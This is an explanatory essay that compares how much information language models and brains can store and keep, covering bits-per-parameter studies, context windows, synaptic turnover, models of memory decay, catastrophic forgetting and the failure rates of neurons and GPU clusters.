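*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much models store when they are trained on facts instead of random strings. The facts described up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify, and a university was one of 300, which takes about 8. Each person's details came to roughly 48 bits. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in varied wording stored about 2 bits per parameter and could use the facts to answer questions. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

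Junk data also reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special token marked the start of each useful text, much as a web address identifies a page's source, they stored half as much as without the junk.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Their largest set of facts still comes to only 2.2 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted. It had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that memorised it had 316,000 parameters in its embedding table, which lists the numbers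 for each token, because every person or place in the data had its own token. It had another 4,617 parameters outside the table. Counting only those would give about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold.

Theoretical results need similar care. According to *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), a transformer can memorise N suitably distinct examples with a number of parameters proportional to √N. But N random yes-or-no answers contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits. For a million answers, that is about 1,000 bits per parameter, far more than the 16-bit numbers in real models can hold.

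Other measurements used adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on the same kind of random strings as Morris and colleagues. Adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for training the whole model. Adapters of nearly equal size stored about 3.1 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately and 2.0 in the attention layers. On an untrained model, one adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter because the model's output numbers were too small to express a confident prediction. It stored 3.23 after the researchers added one adjustable number to scale up the outputs.

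*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, for small transformers that learned random labels. The figure may be lower partly because each example had only one answer to learn, whereas each random string had 64 tokens to predict, but the networks and training also differed.

| Source | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
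| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger sets | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 repetitions | Invented biographies | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 repetitions | Invented biographies | About 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

All these figures are lower bounds, because better training might find weights that store more. Tan and colleagues' adapters were still gaining a few percent with each doubling of training. Models can also lose stored facts during training. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models whose weights could take only three values, which limits each weight to 1.58 bits. At 50 million parameters, these models learned many of the facts but then lost most of them, ending with 6% of the capacity of a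 16-bit model. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments shrank over time raised the final amount 4.3-fold, to about a quarter of the 16-bit model's capacity, so the training schedule caused part of the loss.

The training method also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in a model's training data. When trained to imitate example answers, the model stored 92% of the information in the codes. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, it stored none, because it rarely produced the right code by chance.

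### A trillion parameters beside a brain

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits it can store 450 gigabytes. Its file takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Each kind of estimate for the brain needs a different counterpart:

| What the figure measures | Trillion-parameter model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts could hold | 2 terabytes | 88 terabytes, from the sizes of synapses |
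| How much random material a network can learn and retrieve | 0.25 to 0.45 terabytes | 2.6 to 38 terabytes, from the theory of simple networks |
| What people remember in tests | No equivalent figure | About 125 megabytes |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, since both figures are limits on how much random material can be learned. The brain's limit is 6 to 150 times the model's. But the model's figure comes from experiments, while the brain's depends on the assumption that 150 trillion synapses work like the connections in Hopfield's or Gardner's networks.

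The model's 450 gigabytes is 3,600 times the 125 megabytes Landauer estimated for people, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model's figure is the most it can store after many repetitions, while Landauer's is what people retain from ordinary reading, looking and listening.

### When the data outgrow the parameters

A model may predict a sentence because it has memorised that sentence or because it has learned the patterns such sentences usually follow. Morris and colleagues separated the two by comparing each model with a larger one trained on much more text. They counted text as memorised only if the smaller model predicted it better than the larger one did.

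Models trained on little text memorised much of it. As the amount of training text approached the models' capacity, their predictions for new text got worse. Once the amount exceeded their capacity, those predictions improved quickly and the models memorised less. A model without room to store each text separately may have to use the same parameters for what many texts have in common. With enough training text, the models correctly completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

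Today's models are far past this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text.

A model may also generalise before its storage is full. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With 7 numbers, for example, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. The researchers trained the models on half the possible problems and tested them on the rest. With 113 numbers, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so by Song and Ye's measure a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

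Small models generalised straight away even when they had room to memorise all the answers. Only larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Song and Ye attribute this to larger models memorising faster, so that above a certain size memorising takes less time than finding the rule. The size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high. A lack of room may still explain what happened with text, but it isn't the only thing that leads a model to generalise.

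### Whether less room makes a better thinker

Song and Ye's results give little support to the idea that limited storage might help intelligence by pushing models to generalise. Their larger models generalised in fewer passes through the data, even when they memorised first. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters roughly halved the number of passes needed.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found that models arrange memorised facts in a way that reflects how the items relate to one another overall, even when this takes no less room than a plain list. Saving space therefore can't be the whole reason that models learn structure.

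Some memorising also seems useful. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* cites findings that large models can generalise better by memorising varied features of the data, but also cases in which networks that memorise fail to generalise. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) identified parts of the weights that models use mainly for memorised material. Removing them left logical reasoning largely intact but made models worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, perhaps because models rely on memorised sums much as people rely on multiplication tables.

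The best evidence on the other side suggests that a larger memory doesn't necessarily bring more flexible thinking. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) concluded that scaling models up had increased their memorised knowledge more than their ability to adapt. But the study had no human scores on its randomised positions, and newer models have overtaken those it tested. It also didn't test whether the same models would adapt better with less memory.

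### Keeping facts outside the model

Developers can reduce how much a model's parameters need to store by giving it an outside store. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the context window. The model still has the facts it memorised in training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a method that goes further, training models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them.

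Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Co-LMLM*. Software first labels the factual phrases in the training text. The model learns to produce a marker when such a phrase comes next, but it isn't rewarded for predicting the phrase itself, so training does little to make the model memorise it. When the trained model produces a marker, the program takes the list of numbers that represents the model's state at that point and uses it as a search query. The program finds the stored phrase whose list of numbers matches best and inserts it into the text, and the model continues from there.

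The larger of the two stores held about 2.2 billion items. A model with 360 million parameters did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. It also predicted text better than a standard model of the same size that had trained on 40 times as much data. Its general language understanding stayed about the same, so moving facts out of its parameters and into the store made it better informed without clearly improving its reasoning. People can correct or delete an item in the store directly, which is much harder when a fact is spread over many parameters.

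### What fits in the context window, and what gets used

By 2026, leading models could take in about a million tokens at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists one million. A million tokens of English is roughly 4 megabytes of text, or several long novels.

The computer needs far more memory than that to work with the text, because it keeps the keys and values that attention uses for every token in every layer. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

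80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

and a million tokens would take about 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's 140 gigabytes of weights.

Text in the window is available to the model exactly as written, but the model may not use it well. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes retrieval from its Gemini models' million-token window as over 99% accurate. Harder tests give much lower scores. In one of them, MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model must repeat one particular answer. This requires telling the requests apart as well as finding the right subject.

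Models in Google's open Gemma 4 family scored between 13.5% and 66.4% on the version with eight requests and 128,000 tokens, according to Google's model card. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reproduces scores that Anthropic published for a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%. Anthropic's own model came first, and newer models have replaced all three, but the scores show that models with context windows of similar size can differ greatly in how well they use them.

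Models can also keep information outside the context window by writing notes to a file and reading them later. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks, which is more than its window can hold at once, and that it improves its work by using its own notes.

### Whether storage limits what today's systems can do

The capacity of a model's parameters limits which facts it knows without looking them up. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones were no better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But small models improved greatly at reasoning over the same period, and Li cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with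 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests.

Storing the billion bits that Landauer estimated people remember would take about 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. Today's largest models have thousands of times that many. People may well use much more knowledge than memory tests measure, so even the largest models may still not have enough room for everything a person knows. Models with 500 million parameters have existed for years without coming close to general intelligence, so the capacity to store a billion bits is not enough to produce it.

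For most tasks, a system with search, files and a million-token window can reach more information than any person could read in a lifetime. Its general ability is more likely to suffer because it overlooks something in the window or fails to turn what it reads into a lasting skill than because it lacks storage. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, although the computers it ran on had ample disk space. Notes can record what happened in a task, but the model has to reread them each time, and its parameters don't change. Capacity may matter more once developers keep training a model on new experience, since *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models, which have more spare capacity, lose less of their earlier learning.

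## How stored information lasts while its material changes

The brain can keep information for decades while constantly replacing the material that stores it. An old person can describe a childhood home, although most of the protein in the synapses involved is probably no more than a few weeks old. Computers have a milder version of the problem of preserving information as material changes, and engineers have solved it. Trained networks have a different problem, which is that training them on something new can erase what they learned earlier.

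### How long proteins and synapses last

*Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* reports half-lives of two to five days for nearly all of the 191 synaptic proteins measured in cultured neurons. The neurons replaced about 0.7% of their synaptic protein every hour. At that rate, half of the original protein is gone in about four days and 99% in four weeks. Most proteins in living animals also last between a day and a few weeks, according to *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*. The known exceptions are mostly in structures such as the lens of the eye and the insulation around axons. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) notes that no molecule known to take part in changing a synapse survives for a lifetime.

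Many synapses don't last either. In *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, Rais and Wiegert (2026) followed 929 dendritic spines in five awake mice, taking images every four days for 16 days. Only 19.7% of the spines were present throughout. Another 45.6% appeared and then vanished, and the rest were new spines that stayed or old ones that disappeared. The number of spines on each stretch of dendrite stayed about the same, and larger spines tended to last longer.

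These percentages depend on the microscope. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* describes sharper images that revealed twice as many hippocampal spines as ordinary images did, and a spine turnover of about 40% in four days.

Spines in the cortex are more stable. In 2005 Yi Zuo and colleagues tracked spines in one area of cortex in adult mice and reported that only 26% were lost over 18 months, which is much of a mouse's life. Most cortical spines could therefore hold a memory for years, but only if something preserves their strength while their proteins change.

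### Molecules that renew one another

In 1984 Francis Crick suggested that a group of molecules at a synapse could preserve the synapse's strength even after every molecule in the group had been replaced. If the molecules were replaced one at a time, those remaining could put each new one into the same state as themselves. Fusi gives the example of CaMKII, an enzyme that helps strengthen synapses. If most copies at a synapse are active, they activate each new copy that arrives, but if most are inactive, the new copy stays inactive.

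The best evidence for a mechanism of this kind concerns two other proteins: PKMζ, an enzyme that strengthens synapses and stays active once a neuron has made it, and KIBRA, which holds other molecules in place. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether the bond between them maintains memory in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (2024). They strengthened some of the synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus with rapid electrical stimulation, and three hours later added a drug that keeps the two proteins apart. The strengthened synapses returned to their earlier level, while unstimulated synapses in the same slices did not change. The added strength did not come back after the researchers washed the drug out, so the bond seems to maintain the change and not just make it detectable.

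The researchers also trained mice to avoid part of a slowly rotating platform where they received shocks. A day later they injected the drug into the hippocampus, and two days after that they tested the mice with the shocks off. The 11 treated mice had lost the memory, while 11 untreated mice still avoided the place. Treated mice could learn a new location normally, so damage to the hippocampus does not explain the loss. A second substance that blocks the bond erased a four-week-old memory, which is older than either protein is thought to last.

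PKMζ's role in memory had been controversial since 2013, when two groups reported that mice without its gene could still form lasting memories. An earlier drug thought to work by blocking PKMζ also reversed synaptic strengthening in these mice, so it must have acted on something else. The two newer substances had no effect in mice without PKMζ, so side effects are a less likely explanation. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues reported in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial for the persistence of hippocampal* (2026) that a related enzyme takes over when PKMζ is missing. Mice lacking both enzymes in the hippocampus learned to avoid the shocks within a session but did not remember from one day to the next.

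A single pair of proteins could not preserve a memory for long, because the two would eventually separate and then quickly break down. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clusters of at least three pairs can replace lost members, using the remaining proteins as a template. The evidence for these clusters is a structure predicted by the program AlphaFold 3 and an experiment on ten mice, in which a drug expected to block the clusters erased a four-week-old memory.

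This is good evidence that some memories in mice need the bond for weeks. But the bond may not explain every memory, or memories that last for decades. In the 2024 study, the drug had no effect when researchers injected it into the hippocampus of mice that had learned to fear a particular cage.

### Memories that move and spread

The brain may also protect a memory by moving it. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many from his early life. Most neuroscientists conclude that as memories age, they come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex.

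In 2017 Takashi Kitamura and colleagues traced this change in mice. Cells in the prefrontal cortex that were active during a frightening experience became able to support its recall over about two weeks, while the corresponding cells in the hippocampus fell silent. Not every memory changes on that schedule. The place-avoidance memory still depended on the hippocampus after four weeks. Moving a memory to the cortex doesn't remove the problem, because proteins there also need replacing, but cortical spines seem to last longer than hippocampal ones.

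Spreading a memory over many synapses makes it less dependent on any one of them. In Rais and Wiegert's experiment, most spines that responded to a signal did so in only one of the five sessions. The share of responding spines on each dendrite stayed about the same, so each dendrite received steady input from a changing set of synapses.

### Representational drift

The set of neurons active during a familiar task also changes over days and weeks, which researchers call representational drift. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues used miniature microscopes to follow hundreds of hippocampal neurons in each of several mice for weeks as the animals ran along a familiar track. Many of these were place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. The sets of place cells from any two days overlapped by only about 15–25%. The cells in the overlap kept their preferred spots, and the researchers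 could work out a mouse's location from those cells alone.

Drift also occurs in animals that perform a task almost perfectly. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Laura Driscoll and colleagues on mice that had mastered a T-shaped maze. Neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to. A program trained to interpret one day's activity did worse on activity from days further from that day.

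Performance can hold steady if the changes cancel out. Suppose a neuron responds to the sum of two inputs, which are 8 and 2 on Monday and 3 and 7 a month later. Both inputs have changed, but the sum is still 10. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses theories in which most drift is harmless in this way. Some of the drift in Driscoll's mice made a fixed program less accurate, so the neurons that read the signal may have to adjust as well.

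Drift doesn't show that the stored information itself has changed. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which changes in how easily neurons fire are enough to produce drift. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells in another part that sends signals to it. Other neurons therefore control some drift, so not all of it is just decay.

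### Why fast learning erases old memories

A memory also has to survive later memories that use the same synapses. According to Fusi, a group led by Daniel Amit ran into this problem around 1990 when it tried to build a chip with electronic neurons and synapses. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing.

A simple model explains why. Each synapse is either weak or strong, and each new memory resets it with probability q. Resetting a synapse erases whatever it held before. A memory therefore starts out in a share q of the synapses, and each later memory spares a given synapse with probability 1 − q. After t more memories, the share that still holds the original one is

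q × (1 − q)ᵗ

Random changes across N synapses create noise roughly the size of √N, and a memory is lost when its signal falls below that noise. With a million synapses, the noise is about 1,000 synapses, or 0.1% of them. If q is 0.5, the memory starts with half the synapses but falls below 0.1% after nine more memories are stored. If q is 0.01, it starts with only 1% but stays above the noise for about 230 more memories. A higher q therefore makes the network record each new memory more strongly but forget it sooner.

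Adding synapses hardly helps the fast learner. With a billion synapses instead of a million, each of its memories would survive 14 later memories instead of nine. *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) assumes that each synapse has an opportunity to change every five seconds. If the synapse changes every time, a memory lasts about 30 seconds with a million synapses and about a minute with a billion.

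Synapses with more levels of strength can store information for longer. According to Fusi, m levels can extend the lifetime by a factor of at most m². For the 24 synapse sizes found in rat hippocampus, the limit is 576, which would extend 30 seconds to nearly five hours. But Fusi and colleagues found that even a small imbalance between strengthening and weakening synapses removes most of this gain.

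"Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories" (2005) proposed that each synapse has hidden levels of resistance to change. A synapse at the top level switches between weak and strong at the first opportunity, and each level down roughly halves the chance of switching. An event that would strengthen an already strong synapse may instead push it down a level. When a synapse switches, it returns to the top. New memories form easily in synapses near the top, while those lower down preserve older ones.

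Fusi and colleagues estimated that this "cascade" would make memories last about 14 hours with a million synapses and almost 60 days with a billion. Their estimates leave out a constant from the formula they fitted to their simulations. Including it shortens the times to one to two hours and about four days, which are still far longer than 30 seconds and a minute.

*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) improved on the cascade by letting the fast and slow parts of a synapse affect each other in both directions. It compares the synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so a change spreads along the row more and more slowly. The large beakers then hold the first one near its new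 level for a long time. The memory's strength falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time since learning, which is close to the slowest fading possible if synaptic strengths are to stay bounded.

The growth rates in this table come from Fusi's 2021 review:

| Model | Initial strength grows with | Lifetime grows with | Lifetime with a billion synapses instead of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, fast learning | √N | log N | About 1.5 times as long |
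| Two strengths, slow learning | Does not grow | √N | About 32 times as long |
| Cascade | √N | √N | About 32 times as long |
| Connected beakers | √N | Nearly N | Up to 1,000 times as long |

The slowest beakers need very few distinguishable levels, only two in one simulation. A group of molecules that renew one another, as Crick proposed, could provide those levels. But nobody has matched the beakers to particular molecules, and the model works much worse if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. All these models assume that memories are random and unrelated. Real experiences overlap, so a brain may not have to store each one from scratch.

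### How machines keep their contents

Computers also hold information in material that changes. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware must repeatedly read each bit and write it back at full strength. Under the widely used DDR4 standard, it normally does this every 64 milliseconds, or about 490 million times a year. The mechanism Crick proposed is similar in that it also restores one of a few fixed states before it has changed too far to recognise.

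Refreshing can't fix a bit that has already flipped. For this, engineers use error-correcting codes, which Richard Hamming introduced in 1950. One of his codes protects four bits of data with three check bits, in positions numbered 1 to 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

- The bit in position 1 checks positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- The bit in position 2 checks positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
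- The bit in position 4 checks positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 flips, the checks for positions 2 and 4 fail. The computer adds 2 and 4 to find the position of the bit it must flip back. Servers commonly add eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets them correct any single error and detect any two.

Other devices hold data for much longer without being rewritten:

| Device | What holds a bit | How long it lasts |
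|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Charge on a capacitor | Needs refreshing about every 64 milliseconds |
| Flash drive | Charge trapped in a cell | At least a year without power at 30 °C, for a consumer drive at the end of its rated use |
| Hard disk | Magnetised grains | About 10 years as a common design target |
| Magnetic tape | Magnetised particles | Up to 30 years in good storage, according to manufacturers |

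These devices use error-correcting codes too. To check a whole file, a program can calculate a short number called a checksum from the file's contents and compare it with one calculated earlier. If even one bit has changed, the checksums will almost certainly differ, and the file needs to be repaired or replaced from another copy. If they match, the file is almost certainly unchanged, even if it was written twenty years ago. People have no such test for their memories and can be confident in a false one.

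### Catastrophic forgetting

A computer can keep a trained model's parameters exactly as they were, but further training changes them and can destroy earlier knowledge. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, and then on problems involving the number two. The network stopped answering the first set correctly almost as soon as training on the second began. They called this catastrophic interference, now usually known as catastrophic forgetting. People also confuse old and new material, but they rarely forget all the old material so abruptly.

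A unit with two weights shows the cause. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A, inputs of 1 and 1 should produce 2, and training sets both weights to 1. In task B, inputs of 1 and 0 should produce 0. Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers it to 0. The unit now gets task B right, but its output for task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, and alternating between the tasks during training would have found those weights. The unit had enough capacity, and its weights could take any value. It forgot task A because errors on task A did not affect training on task B.

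Most remedies for forgetting bring the old task back in some form. The simplest is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does this too. In their theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and then replays its memories to the cortex, which learns slowly enough to integrate them with existing knowledge. If developers no longer have the old data, a language model can sometimes generate its own examples for replay.

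Another remedy protects the weights that matter most. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and trains the network to reduce

error on the new task + sum of importance × (change in weight)²

A network trained this way learned several Atari games in turn, but it did not play them as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

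Results from 2025 and 2026 are much better. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general questions. Training all its parameters in the usual way cut its score by 89%, and training a small adapter cut it by 71%. Their method gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only those it used unusually heavily for the new facts. The model learned as many new facts this way, but its score fell by only 11%.

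How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns a new task. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers, even when both teach the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model already sometimes gives, so it changes the model's behaviour less. In 2026 they got a similar benefit from examples by giving a worked example to one copy of the model and using that copy to teach another, which saw no example, on answers the second copy wrote. A single model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

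In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones forgot more, possibly because their scores started higher and had more room to fall. Most of these experiments cover a few tasks or one set of facts, so they don't show that a model could learn from years of varied experience.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the learning rule corrects errors only on the current examples while changing weights that earlier knowledge also uses, so replay and better learning rules reduce it. The hardware isn't the cause, since the same GPU can train the same network on mixed data without this forgetting, and the computer can restore the old parameters exactly from a file.

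Companies usually freeze a model's parameters before release, so the model can't forget what it learned in training, but it also can't store anything new in them. Preventing forgetting is only one reason to do this. Training is also expensive, and one model may serve millions of people, whose private information it should not mix. If a company updated its model frequently, it would also have to check each new version before releasing it.

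## How long the hardware lasts and what happens when parts fail

A file can keep a model's parameters unchanged, but a physical machine has to store the file and run the model. Processors fail often enough to stop a large computer several times a day, and most neurons last as long as the person they belong to. Bostrom counted durability among the advantages of machines, but both of his claims about it need correcting. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he writes that brains "start to permanently decay after a few decades of subjective time" and that microprocessors don't have this limitation.

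### The age of a neuron

Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. After the 1963 test ban, the excess halved about every 11 years. The carbon passes from the air to plants and from plants to people, whose cells build it into new DNA. A cell replaces most of its molecules, but its DNA hardly changes after the cell last divides, so the carbon-14 in the DNA shows roughly when the cell formed.

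Spalding, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2005), in *Retrospective Birth Dating of Cells*, applied this method to visual cortex from people who had died. The neurons were as old as the person, within the method's error of about two years, while the other cells were much younger. Cells in the small intestine averaged 10.7 years old in people whose average age was about 35. *The Age of Human Cerebral Cortex Neurons* (2006) extended the result for neurons to the major areas of the cortex.

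Dating neurons can't show how long they would last in a body that lived longer. Magrassi, Leto and Rossi tested this in *Lifespan of neurons is uncoupled from organismal lifespan* (2013) by moving cells from the brains of mouse embryos into the developing brains of rats. The mice normally lived about 18 months and 26 at most, according to Yong's *Neurons Could Outlive the Bodies That Contain Them* (2013). The grafts survived in about a third of the rats, and those rats lived about 30 months on average and 36 at most. Their mouse Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that tend to die off with age, lived as long as the rats did, though the cells' branches thinned.

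Lorenzo Magrassi concluded that neurons have no fixed lifespan and might survive forever if the body did. The experiment lasted only three years, so it supports the first claim better than the second. *Postmortem Studies of Fetal Grafts in Parkinson's Disease* describes fetal neurons that were still alive 24 years after surgeons implanted them in a human patient, although some grafted neurons in other patients showed signs of degeneration.

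### New neurons and lost connections

The hippocampus may add some neurons in adulthood. In 2013 Spalding and colleagues used carbon dating to estimate that each hippocampus gains about 700 a day, but other groups looked for young neurons in adult tissue and found few or none. *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025) reports finding the dividing cells that could produce new neurons.

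The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains* describes a search for neural progenitors, cells that can produce new neurons. The researchers recorded which genes were active in these cells from six children aged five or younger, then trained a program to recognise the same pattern in adults. It found matching cells in nine of 14 adults. Critics replied that cells this hard to find may be too rare to matter, and that many of the donors had psychiatric or neurological conditions, which can affect cell division. The cells might also have formed before birth and matured late.

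Even if the estimate of 700 a day is right, these neurons can't make up for losses elsewhere. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes a count in the brains of 94 Danes aged 18 to 93. The oldest had 9.5% fewer neurons in the neocortex than the youngest, equivalent to losing about 85,000 a day. But this compares different people, whose neuron counts varied more than twofold, so age explains only a small part of the variation. Eight people aged 94 to 105 had about as many neurons as women aged 65 to 85, perhaps because people who start with more neurons, or lose fewer, tend to live longer.

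Some regions lose more neurons with age. The same review reports no overall loss in the cerebellum, but a loss of about 40% in its front lobe, which helps control posture and walking.

Bostrom is right that brains decay, but connections decline more than neurons do. A young adult has 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres of insulated nerve fibre in the brain's white matter, according to *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). *The times they are a-changin'* cites a loss of about 10% of this length per decade, or 45% between the ages of 20 and 80. It also cites a 20% lower density of axon endings in the frontal cortex of people over 60.

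Some mental abilities decline with age while others keep improving for decades. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine found that people matched symbols to numbers fastest around the end of their teens, while their vocabulary kept growing into their sixties.

### Neurons without a body

Several companies and laboratories now grow human neurons on electrodes and use them for simple computing, and these neurons last for months. The Australian company Cortical Labs says the 800,000 neurons in its CL1 device work for about six months before they need replacing, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026). That rack, in Singapore, holds 20 CL1 devices with about 16 million neurons in total.

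Brain organoids, small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells, have similar limits. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, report a lifetime of more than 100 days for the organoids that their company, FinalSpark, rents to researchers. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, by one group of users, gives a lower estimate, with organoids staying active for up to about 100 days under good conditions.

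Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, put the lifespan of brain organoids at 100 days to 15 months or more. They attribute the limit to the lack of blood vessels, without which tissue starts to die. A neuron can last 90 years in a person but six months in a device, so its lifespan depends heavily on its supply of oxygen and nutrients.

### What stops a cluster of GPUs

Training a large language model is a severe test of hardware, because thousands of GPUs work in step and one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes a log of such failures at Meta. The company used 16,384 GPUs to train its largest Llama 3 model, and in one 54-day period the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times:

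54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 = 3.1 hours between interruptions

One figure in the log is wrong. Meta attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. Adding faults in the GPUs' memory and other components brings the total for GPUs to 268, or 64% of all interruptions, instead of the 58.7% that Meta states. The yearly rate is then

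268 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 0.11 faults per GPU

At that rate, an average GPU runs for nine years between faults, but a group of 16,384 has a fault every 4.8 hours. The 11% overstates how many GPUs break permanently, because a restart can clear some faults and one bad GPU can cause several.

Newer hardware logs show lower rates. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the rate for Llama 3 was 3.8. GPU faults, including memory faults and numerical errors, caused 251 of the newer job's 678 interruptions, or about 4% per GPU per year. Some GPU faults fall under a separate category for devices on the server's internal data links, and including that whole category would raise the rate to nearly 6%. The researchers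 credit the improvement partly to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly.

Larger clusters still stop more often:

| Meta training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Research clusters with older GPUs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 100,000 | 18 minutes |

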